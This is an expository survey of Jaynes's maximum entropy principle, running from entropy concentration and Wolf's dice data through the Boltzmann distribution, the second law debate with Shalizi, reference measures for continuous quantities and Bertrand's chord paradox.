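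Sanov's theorem extends this from one set of frequencies to a whole collection, such as all those with a mean of 4.5 or more. The probability of falling in the collection shrinks as exp(−N D), where D is the smallest value in the collection. This probability is a sum over many sets of counts, but their number grows only as a power of N, too slowly to change the exponential rate. As N grows, sets whose D is noticeably larger than the smallest contribute a vanishing share of the total.

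*Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* uses this to explain the principle. If we draw large samples from a distribution and discard those without the required average, nearly all the remaining samples have frequencies close to those that minimize D for that average. For a fair die, D is ln 6 minus the entropy, so minimizing D maximizes the entropy. In *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, Grünwald (2008) later proved theorems that include both Jaynes's concentration result and the conditional limit theorem.

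Van Campenhout and Cover also consider the case where we learn only that the average lies in some interval. If the interval contains the original mean, this information has no effect in the limit. If it doesn't, the limit is the tilted distribution whose mean is the endpoint nearer the original mean. Someone who hears that many throws of a fair die averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 should therefore use the same probabilities as someone who hears that they averaged 4.5.

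The theorem has exceptions. Suppose each draw is 0, π or 5. Because π is irrational, the average can be exactly π only if every draw is π. The theorem also fails for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. As the number of draws grows, the distribution of the first draw given the average approaches its original distribution. More generally, if both tails fall more slowly than an exponential, tilting makes the total weight infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

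### What the counting assumes

The argument needs a large sample. If five throws of a die add up to 19, the average is 3.8, and the maximum-entropy distribution with that mean makes six the most probable first throw, at 0.213. Counting the 735 sequences with that total instead makes five the most probable, at 0.199, and gives six a probability of 0.190. *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* (2009) compared the principle's results with those of full probability models of repeated throws. According to the paper, the principle gave unreasonable or even wrong results for small numbers of throws, and its results were still unreasonable at twelve.

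The more serious assumption is that all sequences are equally likely, or at least that we know the weights to start from. This is the principle of indifference again, applied to sequences instead of faces. The information we condition on can make this assumption hard to believe. By Sanov's theorem, the chance that a fair die averages 4.5 over 1,000 throws is below 10⁻⁷⁷. Anyone who saw this would conclude that the die was loaded, and a loaded die doesn't make all sequences equally likely. The maximum-entropy answer still holds if the loading is an exponential tilt, because tilting doesn't change the sequences' probabilities once the total is known, but other kinds of loading can change the answer.

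If we don't know the die's bias and treat every possible set of six face probabilities as equally plausible beforehand, then every set of counts is equally probable, rather than every sequence. In a long run that averages 4.5, the expected frequency of sixes is 0.342, close to the maximum-entropy answer of 0.347. But the standard deviation of that frequency is about 0.15, and it stays there no matter how many throws we add. With equally likely sequences, it is about 0.01 for 1,000 throws and keeps shrinking. The concentration comes from assuming that sequences are equally likely, and someone with different starting beliefs has no reason to expect it.

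Shalizi concludes that maximum entropy works as a shortcut for an exact probability calculation in special circumstances, not because it is part of the logic of inference. The theorems in this section support the claim about the shortcut. They don't cover problems without a repeated experiment to count, such as the probability that one patient carries a gene, and Jaynes meant his principle mainly for such problems. He thought agreement with frequencies was a test that any rule for assigning probabilities should pass, not the reason for using maximum entropy.

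### Jaynes's condition

Jaynes was careful about what the counting entitles us to predict. His Mr. B knows one more expected value than his Mr. A. Unless that value is redundant, the two men expect different frequencies, and Mr. A will be wrong when someone runs the experiment, even though the sequences that satisfy his constraints concentrate just as sharply as Mr. B's. Mr. B may be wrong too, if there is a further constraint that neither knows about.

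The maximum-entropy distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely one to be observed, provided the calculation includes all the constraints "actually operative in the random experiment". We can't determine mathematically whether it does. Jaynes argued that this weakness isn't unique to maximum entropy, since the textbook prediction that a coin will land heads half the time also fails if the coin is bent or the tosses influence one another.

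The maximum-entropy distribution can match the observed frequencies even if the list of constraints is incomplete, because a missing constraint may affect something other than the frequencies. For example, a die that tends to repeat its last face can still show each face a sixth of the time.

Jaynes's favorite example of a mismatch that exposed a missing constraint was Gibbs's statistical mechanics. By 1900 physicists knew that it gave the wrong heat capacities, and that the entropy of real systems was always lower than predicted. The missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels, which Planck, Einstein, Debye and Bohr worked out over the following years. Jaynes counted this as a failed application of maximum entropy that gave the first clues to quantum theory. (The failure showed that something was missing. Finding out what it was took a great deal of other physics.)

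### Wolf's dice

Jaynes also applied the whole procedure to real data. The Swiss astronomer Rudolph Wolf (1816–1893) had thrown a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded the results. Jaynes analyzed the results for one die, and Rau's lecture notes go through the calculation.

The die wasn't fair. In 20,000 rolls, each face should have come up about 3,333 times, give or take 53, but there were 3,932 sixes and only 2,841 fours. The entropy of the observed frequencies is 0.00677 below the maximum, ln 6. Even this small shortfall is significant because its probability depends on the shortfall multiplied by the number of rolls. If the die were fair, the concentration theorem would put the probability of a shortfall this large at about 10⁻⁵⁶.

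Jaynes then proposed two likely physical defects in the die. The maker had dug the spots out of the ivory, so the side with six spots was lighter than the side with one. This should shift the average roll away from 3.5, and the average was 3.5983. A perfect cube is also hard to cut, and the last dimension cut would probably differ slightly from the other two. Faces 3 and 4 are opposite each other and both came up too rarely, so the die was presumably longest in that direction. To allow for this, Jaynes used a quantity equal to 1 for faces 1, 2, 5 and 6 and −2 for faces 3 and 4. It averages zero for a fair die and averaged 0.1393 for Wolf's.

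Jaynes added both constraints together. The table also shows the fit with the average alone, which follows from the same data.

| | Wolf's throws | No constraints | Average fixed | Average and faces 3–4 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,059 | 3,287 |
| Face 2 | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,164 | 3,393 |
| Face 3 | 2,897 | 3,333 | 3,272 | 2,823 |
| Face 4 | 2,841 | 3,333 | 3,384 | 2,915 |
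| Face 5 | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,500 | 3,731 |
| Face 6 | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,621 | 3,852 |
| Entropy above that of the data (ΔH) | | 0.00677 | 0.00511 | 0.00024 |
| 2NΔH | | 271 | 204 | 9 |
| Probability of a gap this large | | 10⁻⁵⁶ | 10⁻⁴² | 2.5% |

The column with only the average fixed corresponds to Mr. A's position. Someone who knew only the average of Wolf's die would have predicted more fours than threes and too many of both, and would have been almost as wrong as someone who assumed a fair die. Most of the improvement in fit comes from the second constraint. Jaynes chose the long direction after looking at the counts, which makes the fit a little less impressive than if he had found it by measuring the die. But he had only three directions to choose from, and choosing among three can't account for an improvement from 10⁻⁴² to 2.5 percent.

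In *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, Jaynes (1989) recalls that he had already analyzed these data with chi-squared, the standard measure of how badly a model fits a set of counts. While recalculating the entropies to check an old computer program, he noticed by accident that NΔH was about half of chi-squared every time. 2NΔH and chi-squared are not exactly equal, but they agree closely whenever the misfit is small.

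The remaining 2.5 percent is below the usual cutoff of 5 percent, and Rau takes it as a sign that the die may have had another very small defect. Three more constraints would reproduce the counts perfectly, and Rau (2010), in *Inferring the Gibbs state of a small quantum system*, asks whether they would be worth adding. For large samples, his rule of thumb is that an extra constraint should reduce chi-squared by much more than ln N, which is about 10 here. Jaynes's two constraints reduce it by 262, or 131 each, while the other three would reduce it by only 9 in total, so Rau would stop at two. He adds that this comparison can only rank constraints somebody has already proposed, and that proposing good ones takes physical knowledge, in this case of how people make dice.

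## The Boltzmann distribution derived from a known average energy

We can turn the loaded die into a physics problem by replacing its faces with the possible states of a physical system, and the number on each face with that state's energy. If we know only the average energy, the calculation is the same as before, and the result is the Boltzmann distribution, the central formula of statistical mechanics.

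A state here is a complete description of the system, down to the last particle. Let state i have energy Eᵢ, and let the average energy be U. Maximizing the entropy with this one constraint gives the Boltzmann distribution, which Gibbs called the canonical ensemble:

pᵢ = exp(−βEᵢ)/Z, with Z = Σ exp(−βEᵢ)

Physicists write β for the multiplier. Different states can have the same energy, and each of them has its own term in Z.

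For a small example, take a system with three states, whose energies are 0, 1 and 2 in some unit, and an average energy of 0.6. If we write x for exp(−β), the constraint is

(x + 2x²)/(1 + x + x²) = 0.6,

which rearranges to 1.4x² + 0.4x − 0.6 = 0. The positive solution is x = 0.527, so β = 0.640. The probabilities are 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154, and the entropy is 0.975, compared with 1.099 for three equally probable states.

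### Temperature as a multiplier

To connect β with temperature, suppose that two systems can exchange energy and that we know only the average of their total energy. This one constraint has one multiplier, β. If the interaction energy is negligible, the probability that the first system is in state i and the second in state j is proportional to exp(−β(Eᵢ + Eⱼ)), which equals exp(−βEᵢ) times exp(−βEⱼ). Both systems therefore have the same β, whatever they are made of. Temperature behaves the same way, since bodies left in contact reach the same temperature.

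The exact relation comes from the entropy. The surprise of state i is ln Z + βEᵢ, so the maximum entropy is H = ln Z + βU. Now let the average energy change slightly, and let the energies of the states shift too, as they do when a piston compresses a gas. Differentiating H gives

dH = β(dU − Σ pᵢ dEᵢ).

The sum is the energy the system gains because its states have shifted, which is the work done on it. The rest of dU is heat, dQ, so dH = β dQ. In thermodynamics, a small amount of heat added slowly and reversibly at temperature T raises the entropy S by dQ/T. The two agree if

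β = 1/(kT) and S = kH,

apart from an additive constant in S. The number k depends on the temperature scale, and a dilute gas is enough to determine it. The Boltzmann distribution gives each atom an average kinetic energy of 3/(2β), while pressure measurements give 3kT/2 with k = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This is Boltzmann's constant.

So temperature tells us how much entropy a system gains for each unit of energy. Raising the average energy of the three-state system from 0.60 to 0.61 raises its entropy by about 0.0063. A cold body has a large β and gains more entropy from a little energy than a hot body loses by giving it up, which is why heat flows from hot to cold. If the unit of energy in our example is a hundredth of an electronvolt, the temperature is 181 kelvin. (An average above 1 would make β negative, as it was for the die with a mean of 4.5. Only systems with a highest possible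 energy can have such negative temperatures.)

In 1965 Jaynes checked the relation S = kH for a fluid whose particles attract and repel one another. He found that along any reversible path, kH changes by the same amount as the thermodynamic entropy, including the effects of these forces on the energy and pressure. A formula of Boltzmann's that uses only the distribution of a single particle instead gives the entropy the fluid would have at the same temperature and density without these forces. The error grows in proportion to the size of the system, so it isn't negligible even in large ones. Boltzmann's more famous formula, S = k ln W, doesn't have this error, and Jaynes showed that it agrees with Gibbs's formula, S = kH.

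### Adding the number of particles

A drop of water exchanges molecules with the air as well as energy. Suppose we know the average number of particles as well as the average energy. If Nᵢ is the number of particles in state i, there is a second multiplier, γ, and

pᵢ = exp(−βEᵢ − γNᵢ)/Z,

where Z is now the sum of these new exponentials. This is the grand canonical distribution. When the energies of the states stay fixed, a small change in the two averages changes the maximum entropy by β dU + γ dN. The corresponding formula in thermodynamics is dS = (dU − μ dN)/T, where μ is the chemical potential, so γ = −μ/(kT). Two systems that exchange particles share this multiplier too, and therefore have the same chemical potential as well as the same temperature.

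For example, a site on a surface may be empty, with energy 0, or hold one particle with energy 0, 1 or 2. If the average number of particles is 0.5 and the average energy is 0.3, the site is empty half the time, and its average energy when occupied is 0.6, as in the three-state system. So β is again 0.640, and the three occupied states have probabilities of 0.277, 0.146 and 0.077. The second multiplier is 0.591, which makes the chemical potential −0.92.

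Gibbs had derived both distributions by 1902. According to Jaynes, Gibbs never clearly explained why the average logarithm of the probability should be minimized, and physicists argued about the method for the next sixty years.

### The heat-bath derivation

Most physics textbooks derive the Boltzmann distribution without maximizing anything. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* sets out their argument, whose essentials go back to Boltzmann. A small system exchanges energy with a much larger environment, the heat bath. Their total energy E is fixed, and every joint state with that total is equally probable.

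If the small system is in state i, the bath has energy E − Eᵢ. The probability of state i is therefore proportional to the number of bath states with that energy. Let h(E) be the logarithm of the number of bath states with energy E. Then

pᵢ ∝ exp(h(E − Eᵢ)).

Because Eᵢ is tiny compared with E, we can replace h(E − Eᵢ) with h(E) − Eᵢh′(E), where h′ is the slope of h. The first term is the same for every state and cancels when we normalize. The probability of state i is therefore proportional to exp(−βEᵢ), with β = h′(E).

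We can test this on the three-state system. Let the bath be 1,000 oscillators, each able to hold any whole number of energy units, and let the total energy be 1,115 units. The number of ways to distribute q units among M oscillators is (q + M − 1)!/(q!(M − 1)!). Taking one unit from the bath multiplies this number by 1,115/2,114 = 0.5274, and taking a second multiplies it by 1,114/2,113 = 0.5272. These factors are almost equal, and the system's probabilities are 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154, the same as before to three decimal places. With only three oscillators and a total of three units, the factors are 0.6 and 0.5, so the probabilities, 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158, do not fall by a constant factor.

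The two derivations start from different assumptions:

| | Known average energy | Contact with a heat bath |
|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | the system's average energy | the exact total energy of system and bath |
| Starting weights | equal for all states of the system | equal for all joint states of system and bath |
| Size | any system | a bath much larger than the system |
| Last step | maximize the entropy | count the bath's states |
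| What β is | the multiplier that enforces the average | the slope of the bath's log-count |

The average energy is an input to the maximum entropy derivation and a result of the heat bath derivation. The bath argument also explains why energy belongs in the exponent, since the system gets its energy from a conserved total. But it applies to a system in contact with its surroundings, and by itself it doesn't give the exponential form for an isolated system whose energy we know only on average.

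### What Jaynes thought physics could do without

The bath derivation assumes without justification that all the joint states are equally probable. One traditional justification is ergodicity, the hypothesis that an isolated system, over a long enough time, spends equal times in equal regions of the states available to it. The probability of a region is then the fraction of time the system spends there. Ergodicity is very hard to prove for realistic systems, and the time required can be far longer than any experiment.

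In 1957 Jaynes argued that statistical mechanics did not depend on ergodicity, or on equal prior probabilities as an extra physical postulate. He divided the subject into physics, which must correctly list a system's states and their properties, and inference from incomplete information. Equal starting weights then mean only that we have no information favoring one state over another. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (Caticha, 2008) traces the demand for ergodicity to the idea that a probability must be a frequency. People who hold that idea will think Gibbs's imaginary copies of a system have to exist somewhere, and may look for them in the system's history.

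In this division, the results depend heavily on how the states are listed. If two particles in two boxes can be told apart, they have four possible arrangements. Two of these put both particles in the same box, so the probability of finding them together is 1/2. Under Bose–Einstein counting, which quantum mechanics applies to photons and some other identical particles, swapping two particles doesn't produce a new state. This leaves three arrangements and raises the probability to 2/3. Rosa (1985), in *Maximum entropy*, concludes from this that the choice of equally probable cases is an empirical hypothesis, which neither indifference nor maximum entropy can supply. Jaynes could fairly reply that he had assigned the listing of states to physics from the start, but then the choice of list contains part of the postulate of equal probabilities.

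### Why the predictions are sharp

The average energy of a single three-state system is a poor predictor of its actual energy, because the standard deviation, 0.74, is larger than the average, 0.6. For N independent copies, the total energy has an average of 0.6N and a standard deviation of 0.74√N. The relative spread is therefore 1.23/√N, or 12 percent for 100 copies and about 4 × 10⁻¹² for 10²³ copies, roughly the number of atoms in a few grams of matter. Jaynes gives 10⁻¹² as a typical relative width in statistical mechanics.

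Van Enk explains the peak by two opposing effects. The probability of each individual state falls as its energy rises, but the number of states rises. In the most probable single state of our 100 copies, every copy has zero energy, yet the probability of that state is only about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Far more states have a total energy near 60, and together they have nearly all the probability. (The concentration theorem is the same effect for frequencies.)

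This is also why physicists can usually ignore the difference between fixing the average energy of a large system and fixing its exact energy. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* presents Gibbs's use of averages as a convenience, because exponentials are much easier to calculate with than a uniform distribution over the states with the exact energy specified. The two approaches give the same entropy per particle in the limit of a large system.

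A sharp prediction can still be wrong, since the width of the distribution depends on the same assumptions as its peak.

### The missing constraint of 1900

Classical statistical mechanics made sharp predictions, many of which were wrong. As discussed earlier, this failure was Jaynes's favorite example of a missing constraint. The Boltzmann distribution shows how discrete energies corrected it.

In classical mechanics, an atom vibrating in a solid can have any vibrational energy from zero up, and for vibration in one direction all these energies have equal starting weight. The maximum-entropy distribution is then the exponential, whose average is 1/β = kT. Each extra kelvin adds the same energy, k, so the heat capacity should be the same at all temperatures. But experiments showed that the heat capacity of a solid falls as the solid gets colder.

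Now suppose the only possible energies are 0, ε, 2ε and so on. The distribution becomes geometric, and its average is

ε/(exp(ε/kT) − 1).

When kT is ten times ε, the heat capacity is 0.999k, so the energy steps barely affect it. When kT is a fifth of ε, it is 0.17k, and when kT is a tenth of ε, it is 0.005k. At low temperatures the vibration rarely has enough energy to reach even the first step, so it absorbs almost no heat.

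In Jaynes's account, Planck found the constraint for radiation, Einstein and Debye for solids, and Bohr for isolated atoms. By 1927, physicists had a nearly complete theory for calculating the energy levels. Jaynes also saw a clue in the measured entropies, which were lower than predicted, as they should be when the prediction leaves out a constraint.

Calling discreteness a "constraint" uses the word broadly, because discreteness removes most of the energies from the list of possible states instead of fixing an average. That list was supposed to come from physics. The heat-bath derivation gives the same heat capacities as maximum entropy, wrong with classical energies and right with discrete ones. So the episode doesn't favor Jaynes's interpretation over Boltzmann's, since a physicist could have drawn the same conclusion from the data without thinking of statistical mechanics as inference.

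### Whether statistical mechanics is more than inference

Van Enk accepts that the die problem and the derivation of the Boltzmann distribution are closely parallel mathematically, but he argues that statistical mechanics depends on physical facts that have no counterpart in the die problem.

The most important reason for using energy as the constraint is that it is conserved. The energy of an isolated gas remains the same, so a measurement of it stays useful. If we could measure the sum of the fourth powers of the momenta of all the molecules, we could use that as a constraint too, and the method would return a distribution. But the first collision would change the sum, and unless we could follow every molecule, our information would be out of date almost at once.

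Van Enk also points out that physics determines when to use each distribution. We fix the total energy for an isolated system and use the Boltzmann distribution for a small system in contact with a large reservoir, whereas a die has no reservoir to exchange anything with. Quantum mechanics also gives a unique way of counting states, but for a die one can assign probabilities either to the faces or to the possible biases, and the answers differ.

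Most of this fits Jaynes's division between physics and inference, since counting states is physics, and so, presumably, is knowing which quantities are conserved. But the need for this physics limits his 1957 claim that the principle justified the usual rules "independently of any physical argument". The principle gives the exponential form without further physics, but it doesn't determine which quantity belongs in the exponent. A physicist who used the fourth powers of the momenta instead of the energy would get a useless distribution even if the calculation were correct.

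### Whether entropy is subjective

If entropy measures a person's uncertainty, it seems to depend on what that person knows, yet ice melts at the same temperature whatever anyone knows about it. Jaynes answered in 1965 that even the entropy of ordinary thermodynamics, which is defined without using probability, is "anthropomorphic".

Jaynes gave the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt. In one set of experiments we control its temperature and pressure, and its entropy is a function of these two. In another set on the same crystal, we work with its temperature, a component of its strain (how far it is deformed) and its electric polarization, and its entropy is a function of those three. Jaynes thought it meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy until we have said which quantities define its thermodynamic state. If we specified all of its degrees of freedom, only a single state would be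 left and its entropy would be zero, so we can't define a "true" entropy that way.

Entropy in this sense depends on the choice of variables, not on anyone's opinions. Two experimenters who control the same quantities will measure the same entropy even if they disagree about everything else. Jaynes also described the number of states compatible with the known quantities as a measure of our ignorance of the exact state and, without referring to beliefs, as a measure of how little control an experimenter has over that state when repeating the experiment.

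Another objection is that ignorance can't explain why anything happens. Parker (2006), in *Thermodynamics, Reversibility and Jaynes' Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, takes this seriously but thinks the rival views are no better off. A classical system is in one exact state and follows deterministic laws, so it is hard to see what an objective probability would be. If probabilities are actual frequencies, we have never observed them for the states of a glass of water, and if they are frequencies in imaginary repetitions, only indifference justifies assuming that those repetitions are uniform. Parker concludes that Jaynes's approach doesn't need to explain physically why gases behave as they do, because it is a theory of inference and was never meant to. Those who want statistical mechanics to provide such an explanation will think that this concedes too much.

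### The second law

The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Jaynes derived it in 1965 with a proof he called "almost unbelievably short". Suppose a partition confines a gas in equilibrium to one half of an insulated box, and the partition is then removed.

1. At the start, the thermodynamic entropy is k times the entropy of the maximum-entropy distribution for the measured energy and volume.
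2. As the gas expands, the laws of mechanics carry each possible state to a different later state. By Liouville's theorem they also preserve the volume of any region of states, so the entropy of the distribution stays the same.
3. When the gas has settled, the new thermodynamic entropy is k times the largest entropy that any distribution can have with the new measured values. The distribution from step 2 is one of those that match these values, so the new entropy can't be smaller than the old one.

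In this example, each molecule has twice as much room, so the entropy rises by k ln 2 per molecule, or 5.76 joules per kelvin for a mole of gas. Jaynes thought the physical reason was reproducibility. If the experiment always ends with the same measured values, every initial state must lead to a state compatible with those values, so there must be at least as many compatible final states as initial ones.

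The proof assumes that the system starts in complete equilibrium, and Jaynes stressed that the law can fail without this condition. In the spin-echo experiment, the nuclei in a sample lose their overall magnetization and appear to have reached equilibrium, but a later radio pulse restores it. A prediction based only on the values measured just before the pulse would be wrong, because the nuclei are still in a special arrangement left over from their earlier treatment.

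Parker, who defends the proof, points out that it works equally well if the second equilibrium comes before the first. The proof therefore doesn't explain why entropy increases toward the future. According to Parker, Jaynes responded that statistical mechanics deals only with reproducible phenomena, and nobody can reproducibly make entropy increase toward the past.

### Shalizi's backwards arrow

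Shalizi, in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, argues that a consistent follower of Jaynes should expect entropy to fall. His argument has three assumptions:

- The laws of motion are reversible, so that each state has exactly one predecessor.
- The observer changes probabilities by Bayes' theorem after each measurement.
- Thermodynamic entropy is the observer's uncertainty about the exact state.

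A system with eight equally probable states has an entropy of ln 8 = 2.08. Reversible motion only shuffles the states, so the entropy stays at 2.08. If an observer then measures a property that four of the states have and four lack, four states remain whatever the result, and the entropy falls to ln 4 = 1.39. Further reversible motion doesn't raise it again, and the next measurement may lower it further. A noisy measurement can occasionally increase uncertainty, but on average no measurement does. The entropy therefore stays constant between measurements and falls, on average, with each informative measurement. Real thermodynamic entropy increases instead, so at least one assumption must be false.

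Shalizi thinks Jaynes's own proof avoids this only because step 3 discards what Jaynes already knew about the gas and maximizes the entropy again using only the latest measurements. If Jaynes kept the earlier measurements as constraints too, the maximum would be no higher than before, and the arrow of time would still point the wrong way. Shalizi adds that Jaynes insisted on using the system's history to explain the spin echo, so he couldn't consistently say that history doesn't count. Shalizi prefers to give up the third assumption and define entropy by the volume of states compatible with the present macroscopic condition. He notes that one can do this and still treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

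Jaynes had arguably already done so. His 1965 paper states that the entropy of a distribution equals the thermodynamic entropy only for the equilibrium distribution, and is otherwise smaller. On this reading, the observer's full uncertainty about the expanded gas stays constant or falls, while the thermodynamic entropy is the uncertainty of someone who knows only present values such as temperature and volume. Parker draws much the same distinction. He lets the observer's distribution depend on the whole known history, and recovers the thermodynamic entropy by using present values alone. This avoids the contradiction, but requires giving up the simple slogan that entropy is our uncertainty. It also leaves open the physical question of why the history of an ordinary gas can be ignored when the history of the spins cannot.

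Bartolotta, Carroll and colleagues (2015) reply to Shalizi in *The Bayesian Second Law of Thermodynamics*. They expect the effect to be small in practice, because real systems are rarely isolated and the ordinary increase in entropy should be much larger than the decrease from measurements, but they still find it puzzling in principle. A measurement today also gives information about the past, so they argue that an observer should revise the earlier probabilities along with the present ones. They then track the cross entropy, which is the average surprise of someone who still believes the original probabilities when the revised ones are correct. They prove that the increase in cross entropy plus the heat that flows out of the system is never negative, where heat is defined in a generalized sense that also depends on the measurement.

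They tested this on a simulated oscillator in equilibrium with its surroundings. At the end of the run, the observer found it at position 2, about twice its typical distance from the center. The entropy had risen by 0.07 before the measurement, but had fallen by 1.61 once the observer took the result into account. The cross entropy had risen by 0.46 and the heat term was −0.40, so their sum was 0.06, just above the limit.

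The new law holds where the old one appeared to fail, but it concerns a different quantity. Bartolotta and colleagues note that the cross entropy of a closed, reversible system stays constant. The gas expanding in its insulated box is such a system, yet its thermodynamic entropy rises.

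## Continuous quantities and the choice of starting weights

Quantum mechanics gives physicists a list of separate energy levels to count, but a length or a waiting time has no such list because it can take any value in a range. This raises an old difficulty for the principle of maximum entropy.

Suppose a factory cuts square tiles, and we know only that the side of a tile is between 0 and 2 metres. The maximum-entropy distribution for a quantity with known limits is uniform, so the probability that the side is at most 1 metre is 1/2. But we also know that the area is between 0 and 4 square metres, and a uniform distribution over area gives a probability of 1/4 that the area is at most 1 square metre. A tile has a side of at most 1 metre exactly when its area is at most 1 square metre, so we have given the same event two probabilities.

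### Why the answer depends on the variable

Changing from one variable to another stretches some ranges of values and squeezes others. If a short interval becomes g times as long, the density there falls by a factor of g, because the same probability covers a longer interval. The surprise −ln p rises by ln g, and the integral −∫ p ln p dx rises by the average of ln g. For the change from side s to area s², the stretch g is 2s, so the integral rises more for distributions that favor large tiles.

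| Distribution | Entropy integral using side | Entropy integral using area |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over side | 0.693 | 1.079 |
| Uniform over area | 0.500 | 1.386 |

Each distribution has the highest entropy when the integral is calculated in its own variable. A change of units is less harmful. For the uniform distribution over side, the integral is 5.298 in centimetres and −6.215 in kilometres, and a negative number can hardly be an amount of uncertainty. But changing units multiplies every length by the same factor, which shifts every distribution's integral by the same amount, so the same distribution still has the highest entropy.

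A constraint reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. Suppose we learn that the average side is 1 metre. Someone who works with side keeps the uniform distribution, which already has that mean. Someone who works with area gets a density for the side proportional to s exp(−1.344s). They nearly agree on the probability that the side is at most 1 metre, giving 50 percent and 51.9 percent, but they give 5 percent and 1.1 percent for the probability that it is below 10 centimetres.

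### The reference measure

Jaynes pointed out that nobody had derived the integral formula for entropy. Shannon's theorem covers only discrete states, so Jaynes started with those and let their number grow.

Place n points along the range of x, and let m(x) describe how densely they are packed, so that the gap between neighbours near x is 1/(n m(x)). If x has density p(x), each point there gets a probability of about p(x)/(n m(x)). Putting this into Shannon's formula gives

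H ≈ ln n − ∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) dx.

The term ln n grows without limit, but it is the same for every p and can't affect which one wins. What remains is minus the relative entropy of p with respect to m. Maximizing entropy for a continuous quantity therefore means minimizing relative entropy, and the solution is the earlier formula with m(x) as an extra factor, both here and in the integral for Z:

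p(x) = m(x) exp(−λ₁f₁(x) − … − λₘfₘ(x))/Z.

The function m is the reference measure, which gives the starting weights. Changing the variable divides both p and m by the same stretch factor g, so their ratio at each point stays the same. The relative entropy is an average of the logarithm of this ratio, so it doesn't change either, and neither do Z and the multipliers.

The two answers for the tiles come from two ways of placing the points. If we space 200 points evenly by side, half of them have a side of at most 1 metre. If we space 400 points evenly by area, a quarter of them do. If everyone agrees on even spacing by side, people working with side and people working with area get the same answer. In terms of area a, this measure is 1/(4√a), and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives 1/2.

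They agree because they used the same m, but nothing so far determines which m to use. If we know only the limits of x, relative entropy is smallest when p = m, so m is the distribution we would use with no other information. Jaynes accepted that choosing m was the old problem of representing complete ignorance, and that maximum entropy couldn't be a full solution until someone had solved it. The standard distributions in the earlier table all assume a constant m.

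### Finding the weights from symmetry

Jaynes proposed looking for changes of viewpoint that leave the problem the same, which mathematicians call a transformation group. He required that the same information lead to the same probabilities, and this restricts m. He called this indifference between problems, as opposed to the older indifference between events.

Take a pipe buried somewhere under a long, straight road. One surveyor measures its position x from a milestone, and another measures from a tree b metres away, so the second surveyor's reading is x + b. If neither has any idea where the pipe is, they face the same problem and must use the same function m. The two functions must also give the same weight to the same stretch of road, which requires

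m(x) = m(x + b) for every b.

Only a constant satisfies this. A quantity like the pipe's position, for which shifting the origin makes no difference, is called a location parameter, and its reference measure is uniform.

For a quantity whose unit is unknown, Jaynes imagined two observers who want to estimate the rate r of some random events, such as clicks of a counter. Their watches run at different speeds, so where one finds a rate r, the other finds qr. An interval of length dr for the first observer has length q dr for the second, and equal weight for the same interval requires

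m(r) = q m(qr) for every q.

Setting r = 1 gives m(q) = m(1)/q, so m is proportional to 1/r. A quantity like r is called a scale parameter. Its measure is uniform in the logarithm of r, so the range from 1 to 10 gets the same weight as the range from 10 to 100.

The physicist Harold Jeffreys had already recommended 1/x for positive quantities, because it keeps the same form when we replace x by a power of x. Jaynes thought that a quantity being positive was the wrong reason to use 1/x. For example, if μ is a location parameter, we can define a positive quantity θ by μ = θ − 1/θ. Uniform weights for μ then become weights of 1 + 1/θ² for θ, not 1/θ.

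Jaynes also applied the method to an unknown probability of success, θ, where intuition had not suggested the answer. He imagined a population whose beliefs about θ conflict so much that giving everyone the same new evidence leaves the overall spread of beliefs unchanged. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence multiplies everyone's odds, θ/(1 − θ), by the same factor, so the logarithm of the odds shifts by a constant, like the pipe's position. Uniform weights for the logarithm are unchanged by such a shift, and they correspond to weights proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) for θ.

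Bayes and Laplace had used uniform weights for θ. After three successes in four trials, uniform weights give another success a probability of 4/6, while Jaynes's weights give it 3/4, the observed frequency. Jaynes showed that his weights become uniform after one success and one failure, so someone who already knows that both results are possible should start with uniform weights. A chemist with a jar of an unknown compound doesn't know this, and after seeing one sample dissolve will expect every other sample to dissolve too. Uniform weights would give the next sample only a 2/3 probability of dissolving.

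### Weights that add up to infinity

None of these measures is a probability distribution, because the total weight is infinite. In Jaynes's view, this shows that complete ignorance is an idealization. No earthly problem stays the same when it is shifted from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula, or rescaled from an atom to a galaxy. He thought the symmetry argument still held within the range where we really are ignorant. He also saw m as only the first step, because constraints would then turn it into a realistic distribution.

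Constraints don't always do this. For the bus with an average wait of 10 minutes, uniform weights gave a 5 percent chance of waiting more than half an hour. The scale-parameter weights give a density proportional to exp(−λx)/x, whose integral near zero is infinite for every λ, so there is no solution. We can get one by setting a minimum wait, but the answer depends on the minimum we choose. The chance of waiting more than half an hour is about 9 percent with a minimum of one second and about 7 percent with a minimum of one minute.

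The tiles have the same problem. If the side is a scale parameter, so is the area, and the two people agree at last. But they need a smallest tile. If it has a side of 2 centimetres, the probability of a side of at most 1 metre is 0.85, and if it has a side of 2 millimetres, the probability is 0.90. Neither 1/2 nor 1/4 survives. (One could also object that anyone who knows the 2-metre limit isn't ignorant of the scale.)

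### Bertrand's chords

The best-known test of the method is a puzzle by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the center at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle.

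Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, identifies exactly two strategies for resolving the puzzle. The distinction strategy, which he associates with Louis Marinoff, treats Bertrand's question as several questions, each with its own answer. The well-posing strategy, represented mainly by Jaynes, treats it as one question with one answer. Jaynes noted that the puzzle doesn't give the exact position of the circle, so the answer can't depend on it. If we throw straight lines at random, moving the circle slightly must not change the distribution of chords, and this leads to a probability of 1/2. He added that an experimenter would need microscopic control over the lines to produce any other distribution consistently.

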